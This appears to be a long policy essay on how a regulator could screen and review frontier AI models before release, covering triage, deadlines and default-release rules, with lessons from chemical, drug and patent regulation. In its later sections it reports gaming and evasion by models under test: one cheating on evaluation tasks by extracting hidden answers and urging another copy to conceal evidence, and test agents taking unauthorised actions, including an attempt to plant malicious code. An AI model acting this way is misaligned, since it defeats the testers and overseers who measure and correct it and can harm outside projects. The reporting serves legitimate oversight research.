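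Black and Baldwin also warn of "model myopia", in which officials become committed to warning signs drawn from past experience. Following the framework is safest for an official's career, so new dangers outside it go unnoticed. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, securitisation, the practice of bundling loans into tradable investments, helped to concentrate risk, but regulators assumed that it spread risk and made the banking system safer. Supervisors also focused on individual firms and paid too little attention to the connections between them. An agency that scores AI models one at a time could make the same mistake if the danger came from many AI agents working together.

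Officials may also trust a company's precautions too much. When some regulators compared past assessments with later events, they found their supervisors had overrated firms' management and controls by about 30 per cent. An error of that size could easily change a model's track. Suppose the AI agency divides its risk score by a rating for the developer's controls, where 1 is average. A model with a score of 15 and average controls should stay at 15. If officials overrate the controls by 30 per cent, the score falls to 11.5, below a cut-off of 12.

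Reviewers who rank submissions by risk alone could misdirect their effort even if the scores are accurate. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, Millco and Scatterco. Millco presents 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement would cut that to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same money would cut its risk only to 70. A regulator that spends the £5,000 on the company with the higher score cuts risk by 20 units instead of 60. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it spent a month on a model whose developer had no intention of changing anything, while a slightly less dangerous model was released with a flaw that its developer would gladly have fixed.

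Ranking uncooperative developers lower would reward them for refusing to cooperate. Black and Baldwin therefore want regulators to assess how easily they can change a firm's behaviour separately from how dangerous the firm is. Officials would then have to decide openly which matters more in a given case. An agency with the power to block a release would face less of this dilemma, because it could prevent the harm without the developer's help.

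*When risk-based regulation aims low* points out that low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what an agency regulates. Small risks can add up, and an agency that ignores submissions with low scores may not notice when a risk has grown.

Black and Baldwin draw on the experience of particular regulators and don't compare agencies that use risk scores with similar agencies that don't. They explain convincingly how scores go wrong, but they can't establish that an agency would do better without one. The Gujarat simulations suggest it would often do worse. An overloaded AI agency should therefore probably use a screen, provided it has some way to find out what the screen misses.

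### Giving some low-scoring models a full review

An agency that fully reviews only high-scoring models learns almost nothing about the others. If it finds no dangerous models among those with low scores, the screen may be accurate, or the agency may have missed dangerous models because it didn't fully review them. Scoring errors can also reinforce themselves. If the formula gives small developers low scores and testers never examine their models, the agency's records will contain no dangerous models from small developers, and officials may take that as a reason to lower their scores further.

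Incidents after release reveal some of the risky models that screening missed, but only when someone notices the harm and traces it to the model. A better method is to fully review a random sample of the models that screening exempted. The Hampton Review, a 2005 British government report that promoted risk-based regulation, said inspection should "always include a small element of random inspection", as Black and Baldwin report. They add that random checks can uncover new kinds of risk only if inspectors look beyond their usual framework. AI testers who just repeated the screening questions more slowly would probably miss the same things.

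Officials can estimate how many dangerous models the screen missed because every screened-out model has a known chance of being selected for full review. In the worked example, the 80 per cent screen leaves 75 models without a full review, and one of them is dangerous. If the agency fully reviews five of the 75, each dangerous model it finds represents about 15 dangerous models among the 75.

But five reviews a year are too few for a reliable answer. The agency would have only a 6 per cent chance of reviewing the dangerous model and detecting the danger. In most years it would find nothing and might conclude that its screen was perfect. If it did find the model, it would estimate 15 misses when there was only one. Even if 25 random reviews over five years found nothing, as many as 11 per cent of the screened-out models, or about eight a year, could still be dangerous at the usual 95 per cent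 confidence level.

Random reviews also take time away from the models that look dangerous. If the agency moves five of its 25 full reviews to the random sample and drops five selected models at random, it finds about 2.9 dangerous models a year instead of 3.6. The loss would be smaller if it dropped the five selected models with the lowest scores, assuming the score has some predictive value near the cut-off.

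Officials can learn more from a small sample by recording how far each full review departed from the screen's prediction. If the screen predicted that a model would complete 20 of 100 hacking tasks and testers got it to complete 45, the screen underestimated the model, which is a problem even if the model isn't dangerous. Every random review then gives some information, which a count of dangerous models often wouldn't because it is usually zero. CAISI and UK AISI could also pool their results if they agreed on common measures. Officials could review more of the models just below the cut-off, where misses seem most likely, as long as every other model kept some known chance of selection.

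Random selection may also make developers more careful. A company has less reason to check a model thoroughly if it knows that a low score rules out a full review. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), which discusses research by Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel on American workplace inspections, says that some randomness keeps firms "a little on their toes". The federal safety agency had chosen workplaces for its largest inspection programme partly at random, so researchers could study safety records after an inspection and look for better ways to choose targets.

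Some evidence suggests that inspections aimed at high risks can harm work on lower ones. *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* (2019), an experiment with financial auditors, found that the prospect of risk-based inspection increased effort on higher-risk clients but worsened decisions about lower-risk ones. The researchers attributed the worse decisions to anxiety rather than neglect, so more random checks might not have helped those auditors. A developer's safety team could likewise make worse decisions about its other models if it worried only about the one it expected officials to examine.

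For any of this to work, the selection has to be random. An official who can replace a difficult submission with an easier one will be tempted to do so in a busy month, and the agency will then underestimate how much its screening misses. Someone outside the review team should select the submissions after the screening scores are final, and the agency should record every substitution and the reason for it. Outsiders could check the result only if the agency published its triage decisions.

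## Review deadlines and what happens when they expire

Even after a screen has reduced the number of full reviews, some will take longer than the law allows. When a review passes its deadline, the developer may deploy the model under a default-release rule but has to keep waiting under a default-hold rule.

What happens when the deadline expires also determines who gains from delay. If the developer may then release the model, a developer that expects bad results has a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. If the model stays on hold until the reviewer decides, an official who wants to avoid a difficult decision can postpone it, and the developer has no refusal to appeal.

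### Four American proposals

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November. Two older bills take different approaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

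| Proposal | Time limit | Power to block | If reviewers run out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | A limit fixed by statute, with no number proposed | None | The developer may deploy without penalty |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 days | Deployment generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may deploy |
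| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | None | No approval step, but no deployment unless the developer takes part and supplies what officials request | No rule; the result depends on what taking part means |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | 90 days after officials accept the developer's notice | Yes, after a review | No express rule; the ban covers only models that officials have prohibited |

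OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before public release, after which the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI didn't finish the evaluation, there would be no findings to publish. The blueprint excuses the developer whenever CAISI is late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", wording broad enough to cover delays the developer caused.

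Another part of the blueprint would give some developers a reason to wait anyway, by having federal agencies ban frontier models from government-owned systems unless they have a recognised safety evaluation. A company that sells to the government might therefore prefer a late evaluation to none. But as a comment quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* notes, the blueprint is unclear about what should happen if testing suggests a model is too dangerous to deploy.

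The American AI Security Act would give officials more power, so a missed deadline would matter more. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access to the model for 30 days, with one optional 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations if the extended review finished by day 60, but could ignore them if it finished later. A late NSA review would also have no obvious substitute. Gottheimer told an audience in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk.

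The 2024 Senate bill has a stricter penalty, up to ten years in prison for a developer that knowingly deploys a prohibited model, but it doesn't require officials to review the models they are notified about. Under section 5(d), they "may" begin a review when they receive a developer's notice. If they do, they assess the developer's own test results against a standard rubric. The bill doesn't expressly forbid release in the meantime, although it lets the Commerce Secretary issue timing rules that could require developers to file well before launch. It also gives priority to second reviews of models that officials have already prohibited, so an overloaded office would review those before models that nobody had examined.

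The 2024 bill doesn't say whether officials could still prohibit a model after the 90 days had passed, but American courts would probably let them. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Labor Department could still recover misspent grant money after missing a 120-day statutory deadline, because Congress had not said that missing it would end the department's power to act. A developer that launched on day 91 would therefore risk having its model prohibited. A law that expressly permitted release after the deadline would remove that risk.

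The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no review deadline. A developer complies by participating in an Energy Department evaluation programme and handing over what officials request, which can include training data and model weights. The penalty for deploying without doing so is at least $1 million a day. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a nonprofit concerned with superintelligent AI, interprets this as a duty to disclose before deployment. Under that interpretation, a developer that had answered every request could launch while the tests were still running. But the bill doesn't define participation. If the department decided that participation included completing the tests, developers would have to wait for them to finish, with no limit on how long that could take.

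A default hold would also leave the developer free to use the model internally. MIRI points out that the bill doesn't require disclosure before training or internal use. A company could therefore spend a six-month wait using the model to build its successor.

### The argument over default release

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes the main objection to OpenAI's deadline. She argues that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Most laws that require permission keep a product off the market until it has been examined, whereas under the blueprint a model would go on sale if the regulator was too busy to examine it in time. She thinks the blueprint's other safeguards, disclosure and liability after severe harm, are workable for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, since a court award can't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

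The objection is strong because overload is likely. In the earlier queueing example, a team running at 80 per cent of capacity missed a one-month deadline in 55 per cent of cases. Missed deadlines would be most common when several developers launched powerful models at once, which may be when officials most need to know what those models can do. A legislature could make the problem worse by cutting the agency's budget, without voting to weaken the law.

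Supporters of default release have two good arguments. The first is that delay can be harmful, since a new model may find software flaws that defenders need to fix, or have better safeguards than the one people are using. The second is that an agency with an unlimited hold could block a release by doing nothing, without needing evidence or giving reasons. That would suit an official who wanted to punish a company for political disloyalty. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release a model is a legitimate aim, but she objects that OpenAI's version removes the only hard stop. Anthropic's competing framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

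A rough calculation shows when a hold is worth its cost. Let *c* be the cost of each week's delay and *T* the number of weeks the hold lasts. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that finishing the review would reveal the danger, and *H* the harm that officials could then prevent. A hold is worthwhile if:

p × q × H > c × T

Suppose a week's delay costs $50 million, one model in 20 is dangerous and the rest of the review would detect 90 per cent of dangers. A four-week hold costs $200 million, so it pays for itself if the harm it could prevent, *H*, exceeds about $4.4 billion. If the backlog stretches the hold to 12 weeks, that threshold rises to about $13.3 billion. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows why the same default doesn't suit every model. If the developer hosts the model, *H* includes only the harm done before testers finish the review,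 because officials may still be able to withdraw the model after launch, but if the developer publishes the weights, *H* includes all the harm that anyone later does with them.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The United States has tried both defaults for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend that period by up to 90 days for good cause. If it took no action before the period ended, the company could generally start production.

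The law didn't require companies to test a chemical before notifying the EPA. Only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). EPA staff often had to predict a chemical's effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure. To restrict a chemical or demand tests, they had to justify the decision with whatever information they had. By 2005 the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted since 1979, or 11 per cent.

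EPA staff screened each notice in the first few weeks and dropped those that seemed harmless, so default release of the other 89 per cent was partly a form of triage. If staff found a problem late, they could ask the company to suspend the review period while the two sides negotiated restrictions, and the company had reason to agree because it knew the EPA might otherwise issue an order. But the EPA didn't have to find that a chemical was safe enough, so an outsider who saw a company start production after 90 days couldn't tell whether the staff had examined the chemical carefully or had run out of time.

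Congress changed the default in June 2016 with the Lautenberg Act, which requires the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical. The EPA can find that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, or that it isn't likely to. If the EPA finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that there isn't enough information to judge, it has to impose restrictions. The company can't begin production until the EPA has made its finding and taken any action the finding requires. The 90-day limit remains, but if the EPA misses it, the company gets only a refund of its fee and has to keep waiting.

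The new duty applied immediately, even to notices already under review, and the EPA restarted the review period for those. The agency has said that before 2016 it made formal findings on only about one in five submissions, so the number of findings it had to make rose roughly fivefold. By January 2017, more than 600 chemicals were waiting. In August 2017, the EPA announced that it had eliminated the backlog and that its caseload was back to normal.

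Companies still waited well beyond 90 days. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reported that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10 per cent of its new-chemical reviews on time. GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning. In May 2025, the EPA counted over 504 new chemicals past the statutory limit when it announced that it would move more than 130 experts to overdue chemical and pesticide reviews. An agency can bring its caseload down to a normal level and still finish most reviews late, so the 2017 announcement was a poor guide to how the new system would work.

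The amendment ended approval by default when a review deadline expired, but Congress did not give the EPA enough staff to make the required findings on time. Completion times measure the resulting delays but not how much harm the EPA prevented, because nobody knows which chemicals would have caused harm under the old rule.

The refund is a weak incentive because it costs the EPA little. The standard fee for a new-chemical notice was $16,000 from 2018 and rose to $37,000 in 2024. A larger refund would be worse, because an agency that missed many deadlines would have to cut staff and would then miss even more. An AI agency that charged the $930,000 per review estimated earlier and missed 55 per cent of its deadlines would repay more than half its fee income.

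A long hold would also hurt an AI developer more than a chemical company. A new solvent may sell for decades, so a year's wait removes little of its commercial life, but a frontier model may have a better successor within months. If an AI agency were as late as the EPA has been, default hold would amount to a ban on many models, and developers would press the agency hard to approve them with little examination. But the old chemicals rule wouldn't suit AI well either. The EPA could compare a new chemical with thousands of known ones, while AI testers have far fewer earlier models to learn from.

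### Paying for faster drug reviews

Drug regulation has kept default hold but added deadlines that the regulator takes seriously. Since 1962 a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. The law gave the agency 180 days to act on an application, but by the early 1990s approval often took more than two years. Drug companies thought the FDA had too few reviewers and were willing to help pay for more in return for faster decisions.

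Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees and, in exchange, the FDA committed to performance goals. By 1997 it was supposed to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. It later shortened the standard goal to ten months. Congress let the FDA collect the fees only if public funding stayed above a minimum, so that the fees couldn't replace it. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

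If the FDA misses a review goal, the drug stays off the market. The goal only requires the agency to act on the application, so a reviewer can meet the deadline by sending the company a list of problems instead of an approval. The agency still has a strong reason to be on time. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates the next set of goals with the industry. If the programme lapsed, the agency would lose the fees that pay many of its reviewers.

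The FDA's median approval time for new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). Extra staff and deadlines came at the same time, so these figures can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines had made decisions worse. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared post-market safety problems in drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those in drugs approved at other times.

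| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The wide intervals make the size of the effect very uncertain. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10 per cent for drugs approved just before the deadline. The ends of the interval would imply rates of 2.6 and 36 per cent.

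In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, the FDA's Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple disputed the underlying data and reported that the association did not hold in their own analysis. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved just before deadlines had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review, which could explain the pattern.

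The link with safety is plausible but less certain than the bunching, partly because Carpenter led both studies and partly because the drugs approved close to a deadline may have been harder cases. A difficult drug would take longer to review and might also cause more problems later, even if nobody rushed the review.

Faster approval also helped patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee programme saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years to drugs approved under the programme and later withdrawn for safety reasons. On these figures, the deadlines were worth having even if some decisions were worse. The estimate depends on how much good each drug did. A similar calculation for AI would be far more speculative, because no one can yet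 estimate the benefit of getting a model a month earlier or the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe.

AI reviewers would probably bunch their decisions near the deadline too. The last two months of a 12-month drug review correspond to the last five days of a 30-day model review. A hurried FDA reviewer can refuse approval for now, which keeps the drug off the market. Under the American AI Security Act, a hurried NSA reviewer might similarly delay a release by issuing recommendations that the developer couldn't carry out quickly. CAISI couldn't do this under OpenAI's blueprint, because its recommendations wouldn't bind the developer.

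A fee agreement could still help an AI agency, because it would give developers a reason to support a larger staff instead of a weaker law. But the agency would be negotiating its deadlines with about five companies, far fewer than the FDA does. Congress should probably set the deadlines itself and adjust them only after the agency has published how often it misses them and what work its testers leave unfinished.

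### One extension

Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. It is the easiest alternative to add to a bill, and the American AI Security Act already includes one. But it helps least where the agency needs it most. In the earlier queueing example, doubling the time limit squares the chance of missing it:

| Share of capacity in use | Chance of missing 30 days | Chance of missing 60 days |
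|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 5% |
| 80% | 55% | 30% |
| 90% | 74% | 55% |

An agency with plenty of spare capacity would finish nearly every review on time, while one close to its limit would still miss more than half its deadlines. If submissions exceeded capacity, an extension would only postpone the problem. A law with an extension also still needs to specify what happens if a review is unfinished on day 61.

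Officials may start treating extensions as part of the normal schedule. The FDA limits this risk by extending its goal date for reviewing a drug only for specific reasons, such as a major addition to the application, which can add three months. An AI law could require officials to name the unfinished test and explain why the extra time should be enough to complete it.

### Stopping the clock

It isn't fair to hold a reviewer to a deadline while the developer withholds material needed for the review. The best-known example of suspending a deadline for this reason is the FDA's review of thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Before 1962, American drug law used default release, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. The drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer,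 found the safety evidence inadequate and told Merrell its application was incomplete. Each new submission started another 60 days. She was still asking for better evidence when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Kelsey prevented a disaster by repeatedly asking for more data, but an official with no good reason for delay could do the same and turn default release into an indefinite hold. European merger law has a more structured version of this power. A merger goes ahead by default if the European Commission misses its deadline, but the Commission can suspend the deadline when a company fails to supply information that the Commission has formally demanded. Companies and officials also often discuss a deal for months before the formal filing, so the deadline covers only part of the review.

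The same could happen in AI. Because the 90 days in the 2024 Senate bill begin only when officials accept the developer's notice, an overloaded office could gain time by delaying acceptance. A better rule would require officials to publish the list of required material in advance and give them about five working days to identify anything missing. The clock would stop only for items on the list and restart the day the developer supplied them. Shortages on the government's side, such as a lack of secure computing, shouldn't stop the clock, because the deadline would then no longer put pressure on the agency.

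### Passing the decision upwards

The law could send each overdue case to a named official, who would have to allow or forbid release within a few days and give reasons. No model would then be approved or refused just because a deadline had passed. This would be practical for AI because there are few cases. If an agency received nine models a month and missed half its deadlines, the official would have four or five decisions to make each month.

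But the official would know no more about the model than the testers did, and would be easier for the developer to lobby. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, shows how political such decisions can become. In December 2024 its members could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel and referred the case to President Biden, who had 15 days to decide. He blocked the deal in January 2025, and its supporters accused him of deciding for political reasons. In June, President Trump allowed a version of it to go ahead with conditions that gave the government unusual powers over US Steel.

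Referral would work better if the testers first sent the official a short statement listing the tests they had finished, their findings and the risks they hadn't examined. The law could then require the official to publish as much of the statement as security allowed. An official who allowed a model's release despite the testers' concerns would at least have to take responsibility for it.

### Limited release while the review continues

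The developer could also release the model only to a restricted group when the review deadline expired. Vetted companies might use it on the developer's servers, with safeguards on and usage logs available to the testers. Society would get some of the benefit, and the testers would learn how people used the model. Developers already launch this way, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Deciding how limited a limited release must be is difficult, since a single insecure customer could let an intruder in. A law would need to cap the number of users, ban the sharing of weights, and exclude from limited release any model whose completed tests had already shown serious danger. For a cyber model, even the vetted users might have to wait, as the June executive order envisages.

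When the 30-day waiting period for an American merger expires, the companies can generally complete the deal, but the antitrust agencies can still challenge it later. In August 2021, during a surge in filings, the Federal Trade Commission began warning some companies that its investigation would stay open after the deadline and that they would complete their deals at their own risk. An AI agency could send developers a similar letter, but the warning would matter only if the agency still had the power to withdraw the model and the testers to continue the review.

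Companies sometimes wait for a review to finish even when the law lets them go ahead. Under American securities law, a registration statement takes effect automatically after 20 days. Companies going public nearly always include a clause that postpones this until the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission have finished their review, because selling shares on the basis of a misleading document exposes them to heavy liability. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, when most of the staff were away, a few companies dropped the clause and used the 20-day rule. AI developers have less reason to wait, since the law on their liability is much less settled. A rule that increased their liability for launching before a review was finished would give them more reason to do so.

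A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it can't use a limited release in the same way. A hold is easier to justify for open-weight models, with a named official deciding overdue cases so that the hold can't continue indefinitely. During the hold, the developer could offer the model through its own servers.

Limited release has a different weakness for hosted models. Once the developer has some customers, the agency will be under less pressure to finish its review and may move its testers to newer models whose deadlines are still running. The temporary permission should expire, perhaps after 60 days, unless an official renews it and lists the remaining tests in writing. This would give the developer a reason to keep pressing the agency to finish and to supply whatever the testers still needed.

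## Shorter and narrower reviews

Testers who have 30 days to do 60 days' work can meet the deadline by testing fewer risks, working on an unfinished version of the model or leaving an odd result unexplained. The agency can still record a completed review. Research on how officials cope with heavy workloads suggests that they will often take shortcuts like these. A law allows such shortcuts if it requires "an evaluation" without saying what the evaluation must include.

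The best evidence on AI reviews comes from outside testers who examined models before release in 2025 and 2026. They worked by agreement with the developers, so their reports show what a voluntary review covers but not what an agency with legal powers could demand.

### Days of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks with a new model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures in the table may be wrong.

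| Model | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
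| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on its safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. UK AISI had three business days for Opus 4.6. The table covers only models with a published duration, and other testers may have had longer. As miclchen points out, access that begins seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of testing.

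Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The contents page of Anthropic's system card still lists a section on external testing by Apollo. The card explains what happened, but an official who checked only whether outside testing had taken place could record the requirement as met.

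Developers aren't always responsible for short tests. In June 2025 METR published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. It spent roughly one working day trying to bring out each model's abilities, and warned that the models might have performed better with better supporting software. A legal right to 20 days of access would not have lengthened those tests.

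### What the reviews left out

Testers often start on an unfinished model. METR's timeline of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, shows how much time they can lose this way. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November. Apart from some work on the early version, METR collected the published results after the bug notice, in a week at most.

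**Risk areas.** METR assessed whether that model could greatly speed up AI research or keep itself running beyond human control. It did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), its persuasive abilities, or its usefulness for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also left out sabotage inside the company, because a convincing assessment might have required much closer work with OpenAI. These choices are reasonable for a specialist group, but an agency that relied on the report alone would not learn whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

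An agency short of time may do better to test every area briefly than to drop some. Suppose a model is dangerous in one of five areas, and a full test of that area would detect the danger 90 per cent of the time. An agency with time for three full tests has a 54 per cent chance of finding the danger. If it instead gives all five areas three-fifths of the usual time, the chance rises to 75 per cent, assuming as before that each further hour of testing finds less. This advantage disappears if setting up each test takes 40 per cent of its full time, so agencies can cover more risks if they keep their tests ready to run.

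**Access without safeguards.** Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only prompt a model and read its output. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. White-box access lets testers fully examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Even black-box access can include a version without safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and could read the model's unedited reasoning.

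Deep access has its own dangers. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a UK AISI test with internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. An agency that insists on such access will need secure facilities, and a busy one may settle for testing the customer version because it is easier to handle.

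A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because testers gave it poor tools. METR tested o3 and o4-mini in a "relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and expected that more effort to bring out the models' abilities would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*.

More time might not have solved METR's problem in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

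| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR finished its review without a usable result from its main test.

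OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them, but warned that a better-behaved successor might just have learned to evade monitoring. It said that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this without deep access to the company's systems. One of Apollo's findings was also hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests or may have stopped mentioning them, and testers can't find out which once their time is up.

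Most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Reviewers can partly make up for this with documents. When METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared unpublished evidence. This let METR pursue doubts that a fixed set of tests would have left open, though it still depended on Anthropic for the answers.

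### Reported limits and inferred ones

The testers reported most of these limits themselves. METR stated which risks it had not assessed. It also said it had not verified OpenAI's assurances, including the assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, but said it had changed no conclusions because of the company's review. Anthropic said UK AISI's test of Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice".

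None of these reports shows that a hurried review let a dangerous model through. It is also only an inference that launch dates caused the short tests, or that longer tests would have changed a decision to release. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluations from 2025 and only two from the first nine months of 2026. METR may have been overstretched, or it may have preferred the broader assessments of developers' risks that it also carried out in 2026.

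### Patent examiners with less time

To measure the effect of shorter reviews, researchers need many decisions by the same reviewers under different time limits. The US Patent Office has such decisions because it gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through promotions, using about 1.16 million applications. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so permanent differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received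 better ones.

Examiners granted patents more often at each higher grade. In the main estimate, the same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7. The average grant rate across the sample was 68 per cent. In other versions of the analysis, the rise was 10 to 18 points. Within a grade, grant rates eventually fell as examiners gained experience, then jumped again at the next promotion, which would not happen if examiners were just becoming laxer with age.

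Frakes and Wasserman also found signs of shallower work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner must piece together several earlier publications, which takes longer than rejecting it on most other grounds. The share of rejections made for obviousness fell by 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Among inventions also submitted for patents in Europe and Japan, those approved by grade-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time as those at grade 7.

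The study has limits. Promotion to the highest grades also brings less supervision, which could itself raise grant rates. Grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, where supervision did not formally change, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight. European and Japanese decisions are only a rough guide to whether an American patent is valid.

For AI review, the finding about obviousness may matter most. Hurried testers would probably keep the quick benchmark and drop the slow work of finding out whether several modest skills add up to a dangerous one. Whether they then approve too many models or too few should depend on the law. A patent examiner must grant a patent unless there is a reason to refuse it, so lack of time leads to more patents. An AI reviewer is in the same position if the law allows release by default. If the developer had to prove its model was safe,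 a hurried reviewer might instead refuse or postpone more models.

### Busy securities staff and food inspectors

American securities law comes closest to requiring review without specifying its depth. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 obliges the Securities and Exchange Commission to review every listed company at least once every three years, but lets the staff decide how thoroughly, so they can meet the requirement with a quick look.

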